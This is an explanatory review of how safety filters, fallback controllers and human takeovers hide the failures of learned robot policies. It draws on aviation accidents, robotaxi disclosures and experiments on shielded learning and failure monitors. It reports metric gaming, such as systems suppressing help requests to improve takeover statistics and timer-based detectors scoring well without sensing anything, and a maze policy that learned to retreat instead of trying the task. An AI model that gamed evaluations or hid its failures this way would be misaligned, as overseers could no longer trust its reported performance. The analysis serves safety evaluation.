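The calculation assumes that the policy behaves the same way until the first takeover, whether or not the fallback is switched on. This is reasonable for a fixed network that receives no information about the fallback. It is less reasonable if the network keeps learning between runs, because earlier takeovers will have influenced what it learned. An operator can also change the runs without touching the controls, for example by clearing an obstacle that the robot would otherwise have met. If engineers remove the fallback and then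 retrain the policy, they can infer little about the new policy from the old counts.

The tester also has to count every altered action as a takeover. A safety filter that slightly slows a robot changes where the robot will be a second later, so the policy might then act differently than it would have without the filter. If the filter makes some small change in every run, p is 1 and the bounds run from 0% to 100%. The same is true of residual learning, where the hand-written controller contributes to every action.

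On Malaniya and colleagues' pendulum task, the policy and fallback together succeeded in all 100 runs. Every run included a scripted takeover, because the fallback always acts at the goal. By the formula, the combined rate of 100% was therefore compatible with any success rate for the policy alone. Only a separate test of the policy showed that its rate was 77%.

### Failures that developers don't see

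Developers improve a policy largely by studying its mistakes. In the example, a team that reviewed only the failed runs would look at 19 runs and skip the 90 that succeeded after a takeover, although the policy may have made a serious mistake in each of those 90. If q is zero, they account for 83% of the failures the policy would have had on its own. The 19 runs are also a skewed sample, because they leave out the mistakes that the fallback is good at correcting.

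One reply is that a takeover is itself a visible sign that something may have gone wrong, and a computer can log it with the exact time and sensor readings. Phan and colleagues used such records to retrain their rover's network, which then proposed far fewer dangerous actions. On this view, whether failures stay hidden depends on what people record and report, not on the fallback itself.

That is partly right, but useful records take work. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report *disengagements*, or takeovers during testing. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) reviewed the reports for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements on average, some of them "out of an abundance of caution". Only 4% of the reports gave a distinct description of what had happened. A reader can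 count the takeovers in such records but can seldom tell whether the car was about to make a mistake.

*Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (Koopman, 2020) and the posts published with it treat disengagements as raw data. Someone has to investigate each one to find out whether it came from an ordinary design defect or from a situation the developers hadn't known they needed to handle. Even a complete log provides only p and s₁. To estimate q, the team still has to work out what would have happened next.

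Counting takeovers can also make the cars less safe. Koopman warns that if a company is under pressure to reduce how often its cars request help, a car may not request it when needed. In the example, that would move runs from the group of 100 into the group of 900. The bounds on the policy would narrow and the takeover rate would look better, even though some of those runs would end in failures that the fallback could have prevented. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020), another post from Koopman's series, calls disengagements "exactly the wrong metric" for this reason. The greatest danger in road testing is a takeover that should have happened but didn't. The nine failures without a takeover in the example may well be of this kind, and they count against the policy whatever the value of q.

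### Weaknesses that surface later

Engineers knew about fault masking long before robots used neural networks. *Latent Fault Detection in Fault Tolerant Computer Based Safety* (Goring, 1987) discussed how computers built to tolerate hardware faults can hide them, leaving *latent* faults that nobody knows about. Koopman gives the example of a car with two computers, either of which can drive it. If one crashes every ten minutes, the car may still run all day without any noticeable problem. But if the safety calculation assumed one crash a year, that computer is failing more than 50,000 times as often as assumed, and both computers will probably be down together much sooner than the engineers expect.

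The same thing can happen with a policy and its fallback. Suppose a second robot also succeeds in 981 of 1,000 runs, like the robot in the example, but with only ten takeovers. Nine of those ten runs succeed, as do 972 of the other 990. Both robots then move to a building with wet floors, where the fallback succeeds in only 40% of its takeovers. If nothing else changes, the first robot drops to 931 successes and the second to 976, so their failures rise from 19 each to 69 and 24. Wet floors would probably also cause more takeovers, which would widen the gap. This difference could have been predicted from the robots' takeover rates but not from their combined success rates, which were the same before the move.

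An airline accident in 1985 shows how a weakness can grow while an automatic system compensates for it. China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The other engines then pushed the aircraft's nose to the right. A pilot would normally correct this mainly with the rudder, which the autopilot couldn't move. The autopilot held the aircraft level by turning the control wheel to the left, which raises the right wing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) sets out the flight recorder data on what followed.

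| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the autopilot's correction kept growing while the bank indicator showed nothing alarming. The heading changed by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of trouble was the position of the control wheel, which the captain didn't routinely check. He was watching the airspeed, and he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster. Within about four seconds the wheel had returned to the centre, and nothing was holding the right wing up. The aircraft rolled onto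 its back and fell nearly 31,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco with large pieces of the tail missing. Two people were seriously injured.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew knew about the engine problem but missed how much the autopilot was correcting for it and how little more it could correct. On a robot, the corresponding information is how often the fallback takes over and how large its corrections are. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights and both crews dealt with it safely, so masking didn't make an accident inevitable.

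Two years before the accident, Bainbridge (1983) had described this mechanism in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so operators notice the trend only when it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and should also watch for unusual changes in what they control. A gradual decline is harder for a person to notice, so her advice goes against a common engineering preference for systems that get worse gradually.

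In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) used the China Airlines accident to defend automation. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more and wondered why. The captain would then have known about the problem much earlier, even with the same division of labour. Norman concluded that the problem was the lack of feedback. He thought a more capable autopilot could have reported its growing correction in much the same way.

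Norman's argument applies directly to robots. A trigger that reports each takeover, or a filter that reports how far it has changed the policy's commands, would provide this kind of feedback. He didn't think it would be easy to do well. He complained that cockpits already had too many alarms, each with its own fixed threshold, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to present continual feedback in a natural way. He also pointed out that the China Airlines crew had the information in front of them, since the autopilot turned the wheel.

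A later incident shows how a recorded fault can still go unrepaired. In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Johnson and Holloway analyse a Boeing 777 flight from Australia to Malaysia in August 2005. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed in June 2001, and the software had correctly stopped using it, but because of a bug, it no longer treated the sensor as faulty after a restart. This had no serious effect for four years, until a second accelerometer failed and the software started using the first again. The displays warned that the aircraft was close to flying both too slowly and too fast, and it pitched upward. The crew regained control and returned to Perth.

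The maintenance computer had logged the 2001 fault, where ground staff could read it but the pilots couldn't. The manufacturer had let airlines decide on economic grounds when to replace the unit. The pilots also had no checklist for unreliable airspeed like those on earlier aircraft, because the designers expected the redundancy to prevent that situation. Johnson and Holloway don't argue against redundancy, since masking minor faults spares pilots needless work and a separate backup unit made this incident less severe than it might have been.

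These cases support Norman's view that poor feedback causes most of the harm, but they also show why the fallback matters. A fallback can complete the task after the policy fails, so people can no longer spot the failure from the result. Someone has to record it, and someone else has to read the record and act on it. The critics' case is strongest where a developer has added a fallback and recorded only the success rate.

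### Who gets the credit

People outside the development team usually see even less. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) advises readers to ignore demonstration videos. A video may show the one success in 100 attempts. The scene may be arranged to avoid anything the robot can't handle, and editing may make the robot look faster or more reliable than it is. If a robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts, a company that films 100 of them has a 63% chance of recording at least one success. Newman has more confidence in public events such as the World Humanoid Robot Games, where it is harder to show only the best runs.

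Publishing every attempt would solve the problem of selection, but it wouldn't show what was controlling the robot. A viewer may spot an operator with a joystick, but a switch between a neural network and a hand-written controller happens inside the robot's computer, and the arm or leg may keep moving throughout. If the company describes the robot as an example of machine learning, viewers will credit the learned policy with everything they see.

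Road statistics raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In November 2025, Tesla published a safety report on its supervised self-driving feature, claiming "7x fewer major collisions". Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, lists more than a dozen problems with the report. Many concern the choice of baseline, such as comparing new Teslas with a US fleet that is more than 12 years old on average. He also notes that a Tesla driver is supposed to supervise the system, which complicates any comparison with Waymo's driverless cars. Because Tesla's figures cover the software and the driver together, they can't show how often the software would have crashed without a driver.

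When it emerged that Cruise's robotaxis needed frequent human help, many people treated the news as a scandal, which suggests that they had given the software credit for the whole result. Koopman thinks they were wrong to be shocked, since other companies also use human help for good reason. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he argues that a robot which recognises an unfamiliar situation, waits safely and gets help is working as it should. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025) likewise rejects the idea that human backup is a "parlour trick", but says the public should know much more about how it works.

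A robotaxi may ask a remote assistant whether it can pass a stopped school bus, and the answer affects the safety of any children crossing the road. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman objects that letters from several companies to a US senator nevertheless implied that the computer alone was responsible for safety. If the assistant answers correctly, the journey counts as another successful trip by a driverless car.

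## Whether a policy trained with help can work without it

The unknown q in the previous section, the chance that a policy would have finished a task had a takeover not interrupted it, depends partly on how the policy learned. If a filter corrected every dangerous command during training, the policy may keep outputting such commands and do badly without the filter. But help can also let a policy learn what it would never have learned alone, and some policies keep working after their trainers withdraw the help.

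### When safe and unsafe proposals earn the same reward

A filter can make safe and unsafe proposals earn the same reward, as in the earlier staircase example. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a kerb while a car is coming. It can propose waiting or crossing, but a filter replaces crossing with waiting. If Q(a) is the expected future reward after proposing action a at the kerb, then Q(cross) = Q(wait).

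A typical learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it does better than the alternatives. If the policy proposes crossing with probability p, the average change in its preference for crossing is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,Q(\text{cross}) - Q(\text{wait})\,\big] = 0$$

Experience at the kerb therefore provides no training signal to correct a network that starts out proposing to cross half the time. Without the filter, that network has a 1 in 1,024 chance of waiting at ten such kerbs in a row.

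This follows from the set-up rather than from an experiment. It applies whenever a filter corrects actions and the learning algorithm gets no record of the corrections. It is consistent with Oh and colleagues' optimality theorem, which covers only the policy and filter together. Real networks could do worse than a coin toss because they use the same parameters in every situation. If driving forward earns rewards nearly everywhere else, the network may learn to favour it at the kerb too.

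However, the reward is the same only for a proposal and its own correction. Suppose the robot could also turn towards a footbridge and arrive sooner than if it waited. Proposing the turn would earn more than proposing to cross, so the policy would learn to turn. The policy keeps making bad proposals mainly where the filter's correction is about as good as any other action available to the robot.

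Whether the policy can work without help also depends on which action the training algorithm records. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that some algorithms have to store the action the policy proposed, while others can store the corrected action as if an expert had demonstrated it. In the kerb example, an algorithm that stored the corrected action would learn that waiting is fine and record nothing about crossing. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes shields that give the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses, so it never proposes a forbidden one. The paper warns that replacing actions after the choice may bias what the policy learns.

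A filtered robot also spends little time in dangerous states, so its policy gets little practice at escaping from them. Once the filter is removed, one bad command may take the robot into a situation that its training never covered.

### The Snake experiments

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested policies with and without their shield in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake travels along the corridors of a map and picks a direction at every crossing. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour before its rival does, or by cutting the rival off. If the snakes' heads collide, the game is a tie. The rival was an agent the researchers had already trained.

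While the learning snake is in a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each exit at the next crossing. This risk is the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps (15 in these experiments), allowing for the rival's possible moves. The shield blocks exits whose risk is above a threshold. If all of them are too risky, it leaves the safest one open.

The most detailed results are for a neural network called Agent 3. It received 10 points for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie, which encouraged it to take risks by cutting off the rival. The researchers trained it for 270,000 steps under each of four conditions. One had no shield, and another had a strict shield that blocked exits with a collision risk above 1%. The other two used an *informed shield*, which also gives the learner a reward of −100 for every exit it blocks. This penalty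 should make unsafe proposals score worse than safe ones. One informed shield was strict, and the other blocked only exits with a risk above 50%.

Each trained network then played 1,000 games with the strict shield and 1,000 games with no shield.

| Training condition | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off | Average reward, on | Average reward, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 96.0 | 78.1 |
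| Strict shield | 906 | 698 | 93.3 | 39.1 |
| Strict informed shield | 919 | 776 | 97.5 | 60.3 |
| Permissive informed shield | 925 | 741 | 96.9 | 45.1 |

With the shield on, the four networks performed almost equally well, and chance could explain the differences. With it off, the network trained without the shield won 43 fewer games, while the one trained with the ordinary strict shield won 208 fewer, raising the number it failed to win from 94 to 302. The network with the most wins behind the shield, 925, won only 741 without it, so the shielded results did not predict how the networks would rank on their own.

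The rewards recorded during training were also misleading. All three shielded learners earned more reward than the unshielded one because the shield kept them from crashing. But the researchers paused training every 10,000 steps to run 1,000 games without a shield, and in these games the unshielded learner was better at avoiding collisions.

The penalties in the informed shields narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for a move that might lead to a crash several steps later is harder to learn from than the crash itself. Lack of practice in dangerous positions may also have contributed. In a separate experiment with Agent 2, a more cautious learner, training with a strict informed shield led to clearly fewer collisions in the unshielded tests than training with the other shields. Training without a shield still produced the best policy for unshielded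 play.

A simpler learner, Agent 1, gave what looks like the opposite result. It won 96 of 100 games after training with the shield and only 54 after training without it. However, the shield was on in both tests, so they don't show how Agent 1 would have played alone. Agent 1 used only its distance to the next apple and could not tell where the rival was. It could therefore learn little from its crashes, and the large penalties for them probably distorted what it learned about apples. A shield can handle a problem like this, which the learner has no means of solving.

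Training without a shield doesn't always teach a policy to avoid danger, either. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's simulated grids, an adversary patrols the route to the goal. The unshielded learner kept getting caught throughout training, while the shielded learner soon reached the goal reliably. They didn't test the shielded policy without the shield.

These results all come from games with exact rules and a few possible moves at each decision. The table for Agent 3 also gives only one result for each training condition. A thousand games measure one network's performance quite precisely, but another training run might have produced a better or worse network.

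### Penalising corrections

The effect was even larger with a simulated drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies to fly a Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, around a figure-eight in five seconds. The drone earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path, for a maximum return of 250. It also had to respect limits on its position, speed and tilt. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would have broken them.

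The filter simulated the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change that kept it within the limits. To discourage proposals that needed correction, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

Here r is the ordinary reward, the two u terms are the commands before and after filtering, and α sets the weight of the penalty. At the kerb, the robot would receive less reward for proposing to cross than for proposing to wait, even though it waits in both cases. The penalty also grows with the size of the correction, so a slightly excessive command is penalized much less than a reckless one.

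The size of the penalty depends heavily on its weight, α. If a filter cuts a proposed speed from 0.8 m/s to 0.6 m/s, the squared correction is 0.04. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.004 points, tiny compared with a reward of up to 1. With α = 10, it is 0.4 points.

The researchers trained five networks for each setting and tested each network from 100 starting points. The returns in the table leave out the penalties.

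| Training | Average return, filter on | Average return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, α = 1 gave the best return. Without it, the same policies earned 31.2 of a possible 250 and could hardly follow the path. Raising α to 10 lowered the return by only 3.4 points with the filter and raised it by about 180 points without it. A developer who tuned the penalty only on the combined system would have chosen α = 1 and got a policy that depended heavily on the filter, although α = 10 would have produced a much more independent one with less than 2% lower return on the combined system.

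The average return for α = 10 had a standard deviation of 50.0 without the filter and 14.0 with it, so some flights still went much worse without help. A good return also didn't guarantee a safe flight. Every version broke the limits without the filter, although higher penalties led to fewer violations. Policies trained with the penalty could do most of the task alone, but they still needed the filter to stay within the limits.

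The policy trained without a filter earned the highest return when flown without one, but it broke the drone's limits in 82.8% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for the policies trained with a filter. Those violations are harmless in a simulator but could destroy a real drone.

### Training with a filter that will stay

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may come to depend on its filter, but don't consider this a problem if the filter stays on during use. The useful comparison is then between a policy trained with the filter and one that gets it only at deployment. In five flights per method on a real Crazyflie, all with the filter on, policies trained with the filter and α = 1 scored an average of 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for policies trained without a filter or any penalty. Policies trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking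 the limits averaged 311.7, so the penalty gave most of the same benefit.

Two robotics papers from autumn 2026 develop the idea of training a policy to work with its filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the game-playing policies with this filter in place, using only rewards for playing the game.

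In simulation, the policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games. Policies from four other methods, which were trained without the filter and had it added afterwards, won between 40.5% and 53.5%. All five methods had similar safety records. In a version of the game with separate attackers and defenders, adding the filter afterwards reduced the win rates of three of the four other methods, in one case from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting their play. The methods also differed in how they treated safety during training, which may account for some of the gap.

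*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing two policies with the filter, only one of which had trained with it. On a simulated car that has to drive in circles near a boundary, training without the filter lowered the average return from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%. The policy trained without the filter had learned to drive in a way that the filter had to keep correcting.

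These experiments are good evidence for training and deploying with the same filter, and they are consistent with the Agent 1 result. Neither paper tests its filter-trained policies with the filter off, so the experiments don't establish whether robot policies show the dependence seen in Agent 3. *FAITH* lists an unfiltered humanoid, but that robot runs a separately trained policy, so its return doesn't show how the filtered humanoid's policy would perform without the filter.

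### Withdrawing help in stages

Trainers can reduce the help as a policy improves, instead of penalising the policy for needing it. Liu, Corcodel and Zhao (2026) did this in *ELEVATE* with a four-legged robot that carries an arm on its back. The robot had to rear up and brace its front feet against a wall to reach higher objects. An AI coding agent designed the training in simulation, including the rewards and the schedule for reducing help.

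Virtual springs assisted the robot by pulling its body towards the intended posture. The policy still chose every joint command, but the springs made poor commands more likely to succeed. The vertical spring started with a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre, so if the body was 10 cm too low, the spring pulled it up with 80 newtons, enough to support about 8 kg. When the policy's success rate rose above 60%, the software multiplied the stiffness by 0.8. Ten such reductions would bring the pull at the same height below 9 newtons, and the schedule continued until the stiffness reached zero.

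Reducing the springs' help gradually keeps the task achievable. If the springs were removed while the robot still relied heavily on them, it might almost never reach the wall, and the learning algorithm would have few successes to learn from. With a rule tied to the success rate, the help decreases only after the policy has adapted to the previous reduction.

An early version of the policy sat back on its hind legs instead of rising. The agent then changed the rewards and strengthened the springs' upward pull, and with the springs on, the robot reached the right stance in 96% of test episodes. After further training, and with the springs removed, it succeeded in all 128 episodes of the final evaluation. The finished policy therefore didn't need the springs, but the result doesn't show how much they contributed, because the agent changed the rewards at the same time. Liu and colleagues required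 every policy to complete the whole schedule and pass its final tests without assistance before the robot could use it.

The real robot had no springs to help it. It fetched a bottle from a high rack in 18 of 20 trials and moved one from the floor to the rack in 16 of 20. These figures are for a combined system in which a program switches between several learned controllers. The failures came mainly from the gripper rather than the wall stance.

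This is the strongest case for the view that help is legitimate if it can be withdrawn. On this view, springs and human corrections are part of how engineers produced the policy, much like the reward function. If the policy later does the task without them, the skill is the policy's own, however much help it had during training.

The standard depends on what the withdrawal test measures. Without the filter, the drone policies with α = 10 kept their average return but broke safety limits, so a test of path-following alone would have missed the safety failures. Demanding withdrawal is not always sensible, since a filter that prevents collisions with people should stay on even if the policy seldom needs it. The standard matters most when a developer claims that the policy itself has a skill, or when the robot may have to work without its usual help.

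### Learning from human takeovers

A person who takes over can teach a policy more than a silent filter does. In HIL-SERL, a method Luo and colleagues developed for robot arms, the policy's own actions move the arm until the operator steps in, so the policy encounters at least some of the consequences of its mistakes. The algorithm learns from both the operator's actions and the policy's, drawing half of each training batch from a store of human examples and half from the robot's recent experience. The corrections are especially useful because they begin in situations the policy handled badly.

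After one to two and a half hours of training, success rates were nearly perfect on most tasks and, on average, about twice as high as those of policies that simply imitated the same amount of human data. By then, people were no longer taking control of the robot, but a skilled person still has to watch it throughout training.

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to automate most of the operator's job. Their system chooses between three sources of control: the learned policy, a correction that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a scripted plan based on estimated object positions. A person can still override all three for safety. The researchers compared the system with HIL-SERL and two other methods on five tasks with a real arm: moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

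| | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps under human control | 54.03% | 0.77% |
| Training steps under any takeover, human or scripted | 54.03% | 56.04% |
| Success rate after training | 83.67% | 89.67% |

The new system almost eliminated human work, but under both methods something other than the policy still controlled the arm for slightly more than half of the training steps. Reporting only the human takeover rate would make it look as if the new policy had trained almost without help.

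HIL-SERL's 54.03% is an average over all of training, so it doesn't contradict the zero that Luo and colleagues recorded at the end of their training. The tasks and operators were also different. Each success rate is based on 300 test runs, 60 per task, and the two rates differ by 18 successes. That difference is probably not just luck in the test runs, but repeating the training could change it.

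Lin and colleagues don't say explicitly whether the final tests allowed takeovers. They report testing the learned policy itself at several points during training on the ring task, and the last of those results, 88.33%, matches the final success rate for that task. This suggests that the policy acted alone in the final tests.

The scripted help was essential for learning. With neither scripted plans nor human corrections, the success rate after the same training time was zero for both the ring and the towel. When the researchers instead removed the steering towards demonstrations, the rate was 50% for the ring and 47% for the towel, compared with 88.33% and 85% for the full system. A policy can therefore need a lot of help to learn a skill and still use it alone later.

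### When the policy can choose the fallback

Some policies can decide to stop, retreat or ask for help. Engineers usually want the reward for this to be lower than for success and higher than for failure. In *Practice Is Not Free*, the robot's estimates were so unfavourable to asking for help that it never asked. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a small neural network in a simulated maze.

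The network received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 50 steps, 0.4 for going to a safe square that was always easy to reach, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. The goal was reachable in every maze, so a fully competent policy would not have needed the safe square.

With each of two standard training methods, the policy learned within a few updates to go to the safe square every time. Retreating earns more at first, because the safe square earns 0.4, while a beginner's attempt earns only 0.2 on average if it reaches the goal 20% of the time. The policy therefore learns to retreat and gets less of the practice that would make attempts worthwhile. With one of the methods, the researchers also varied the reward for the safe square. At 0.1 the policy stopped using the square, and at 0.2 it learned to reach the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every value they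 tried from 0.3 upwards, it always retreated.

Let p_S, p_F and p_E be the probabilities of success, fallback and error, and let c be the reward for the fallback. Standard training maximises

$$p_S + c\,p_F$$

Success is still the best outcome under this formula, but the pressure to change shrinks as the policy settles on one outcome. Arora and colleagues' alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

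The logarithm of p_S falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the pressure to succeed remains strong. For example, a simple policy might store one adjustable score for each outcome. If c = 0.4 and the policy has a 98% chance of falling back, a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of error, the pressure to raise the score for success is about 0.006 under the standard formula and 0.59 under the new one, roughly a hundred times as much. In the maze, GracefulRL reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than the improved versions of standard training it was compared with.

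This was a small network in a toy maze, but robots that share control can have the same problem. Lin and colleagues were concerned that their system would favour the dependable scripts early on and leave the learned policy too little practice to improve. They applied a small penalty to each use of scripted help and regularly reserved periods in which the system had to leave the policy in control. These periods became longer when the policy made enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it several times in a row, and shorter when it strayed too far or a person had to step in for safety. On the ring task, the policy's share of control among the three automatic options rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training.

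## Whether the fallback works when the policy fails

A fallback is only useful if it works in the situations where the robot switches to it, and these are usually harder than the ones in which engineers test it. A robot that walks well on a dry floor mostly needs its fallback after it slips, someone pushes it, or a sensor fails, and the fallback then has to deal with the same problem.

The emergency stop on a humanoid robot is a good example. An arm fixed to a bench can cut its power when someone presses the button, but a walking humanoid would collapse. Its button has to start a controller that brings it to a stable stance, and that won't work from every position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the stoppability of a state x as

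$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches a stable stance safely and in time} \mid \text{the fallback starts in } x)$$

"Safely" means without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation. If the engineers require a 95% chance of success, they treat every state with a value below 0.95 as unstoppable.

During ordinary walking, the fallback can stop the robot from nearly every state, so random tests make it look almost perfect. If it fails from one state in 1,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random states has a 37% chance of finding no failures. Sun and colleagues train a network to predict whether the fallback can stop the robot from a given state, then concentrate further tests on the kinds of states where the network's predictions are worst. They do this in a simulator because nobody can start a real robot mid-stumble. They particularly want to avoid "false-safe" errors,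 where the network predicts that the robot can stop but it can't.

### Shared causes

Suppose a policy fails in one run in 100, and its fallback also fails in one test in 100. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect both to fail in one run in 10,000. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{policy fails}) \times P(\text{fallback fails} \mid \text{policy fails})$$

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the right joint rate only if the fallback is no more likely to fail when the policy has failed. Suppose the policy fails in 1% of runs, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that also defeats the fallback, such as a faulty sensor that both rely on. If the fallback fails in 1% of the other cases, the joint rate is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one run in 900. That is about eleven times the rate of one in 10,000 that engineers would expect from multiplying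 two 1% failure rates. Improving the fallback in other respects hardly helps, because even if it never failed for any other reason, both would still fail in one run in 1,000.

Real designs have shared causes like this. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the Unitree G1 humanoid in which a small network predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and a learned policy then takes over to protect the head and hands. From their experience with the hardware, the researchers list six causes of falls, including sensor noise and control delays. The predictor and the protective policy both use the robot's motion sensor and joint sensors, so a bad motion sensor could cause the fall, delay its prediction and then give the protective policy wrong readings. The researchers trained that policy with noisy readings, which should help with small errors but not with a sensor that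 has stopped working.

### Late and needless alarms

A takeover can go wrong because the trigger fires too late, because it fires when the policy would have recovered without it, or because the fallback fails despite having enough time. Engineers can usually get earlier alarms by accepting more false alarms. Meng and colleagues measured this tradeoff by varying how long before impact the robot was labelled as falling in the training data.

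| Start of the "falling" label | Stable states mistaken for falls | Average warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s before impact | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| 0.2 s before impact | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| 0.4 s before impact | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

A version that labelled the whole last third of each run as falling gave 1.22 seconds of warning but mistook 4.1% of stable states for falls.

These error rates are per state, and the predictor runs 50 times a second, so a rate of 0.16% means about five mistakes per minute and 4.1% means more than 120. Ordinary walking should produce fewer false alarms than that, because several mistakes in a row would count as one alarm and the simulated test runs were full of disturbances. But a single false alarm would make a healthy robot drop to the ground. When the researchers pushed the real robot, gentle pushes never set off the protective fall.

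Monitors commonly wait for confirmation before raising an alarm. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises one only after its score has been above the threshold for three frames in a row. This filters out brief spikes but delays every genuine alarm by two frames.

Published accuracy figures can also hide late alarms. Many evaluations, such as those in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), count a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point in the run. Successful runs often end as soon as the robot finishes the task, while failed runs continue until the time limit. If every success takes less than 30 seconds and every failed run lasts 60, a timer that sounds the alarm at 31 seconds will classify every run correctly without any sensor data.

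*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a timer of this kind with FIPER, a published failure detector for robot policies, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On a block-pushing task, the timer scored 97.1% and FIPER 71.2%. The timer came close to FIPER or beat it on four of five tasks. On a score that gives less credit for late alarms, the timer was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the timer's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

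A high score of this kind is poor evidence that an alarm leaves enough time for a fallback, although FIPER doesn't necessarily work like a timer. *ReAP* (2026) reports that, with one robot policy, FIPER had better balanced accuracy than another detector, which gave earlier alarms but missed many failures.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting an alarm as early only if it comes before the fastest successful run would have finished. On one set of simulated tasks, its monitor gave an early alarm in 48% of failing runs, compared with 39% for a monitor that had stopped learning. According to the paper, even an early alarm may come after the failure has become unrecoverable. The monitor gave false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful runs under ordinary conditions and in 19% to 37% when conditions drifted in several ways at once. A trigger may therefore be least accurate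 in the changed conditions where it is most needed.

Whether an alarm comes too late also depends on what the fallback can do in the time left. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) studied a fallback for a one-tenth-scale racing car. The trigger calculated everywhere the car could be during the next second and handed control to a hand-written controller that drove slowly if any of those positions overlapped an obstacle or another car. In simulation, with a learned network steering, the car collided in 41 of 60 one-minute runs without the fallback and in 12 of 60 with it. Looking further ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, so the takeovers had probably been too late for this fallback. But the fallback then drove much more of the time.

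The same fallback also caused new collisions. A hand-written controller that steers towards the widest gap had no collisions in ten runs at 0.5 m/s, but had one in all ten when Musau and colleagues added the fallback. The fallback limited the car to 0.3 m/s and stopped it when anything came within half a metre. The other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so they may have run into it.

### Giving up a flip

Some fallbacks can't finish the task and can only limit the damage. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies humanoids doing flips, which last only a second or two. Its system, VAPS, combines three learned policies. The nominal policy imitates a recorded human flip. In training, each attempt ended as soon as the robot strayed from the recording, so this policy never learned what to do after a mistake. The abort policy gives up the flip and tries to land the robot on both feet.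 The protective-fall policy lets the robot fall but tries to protect its head and hands.

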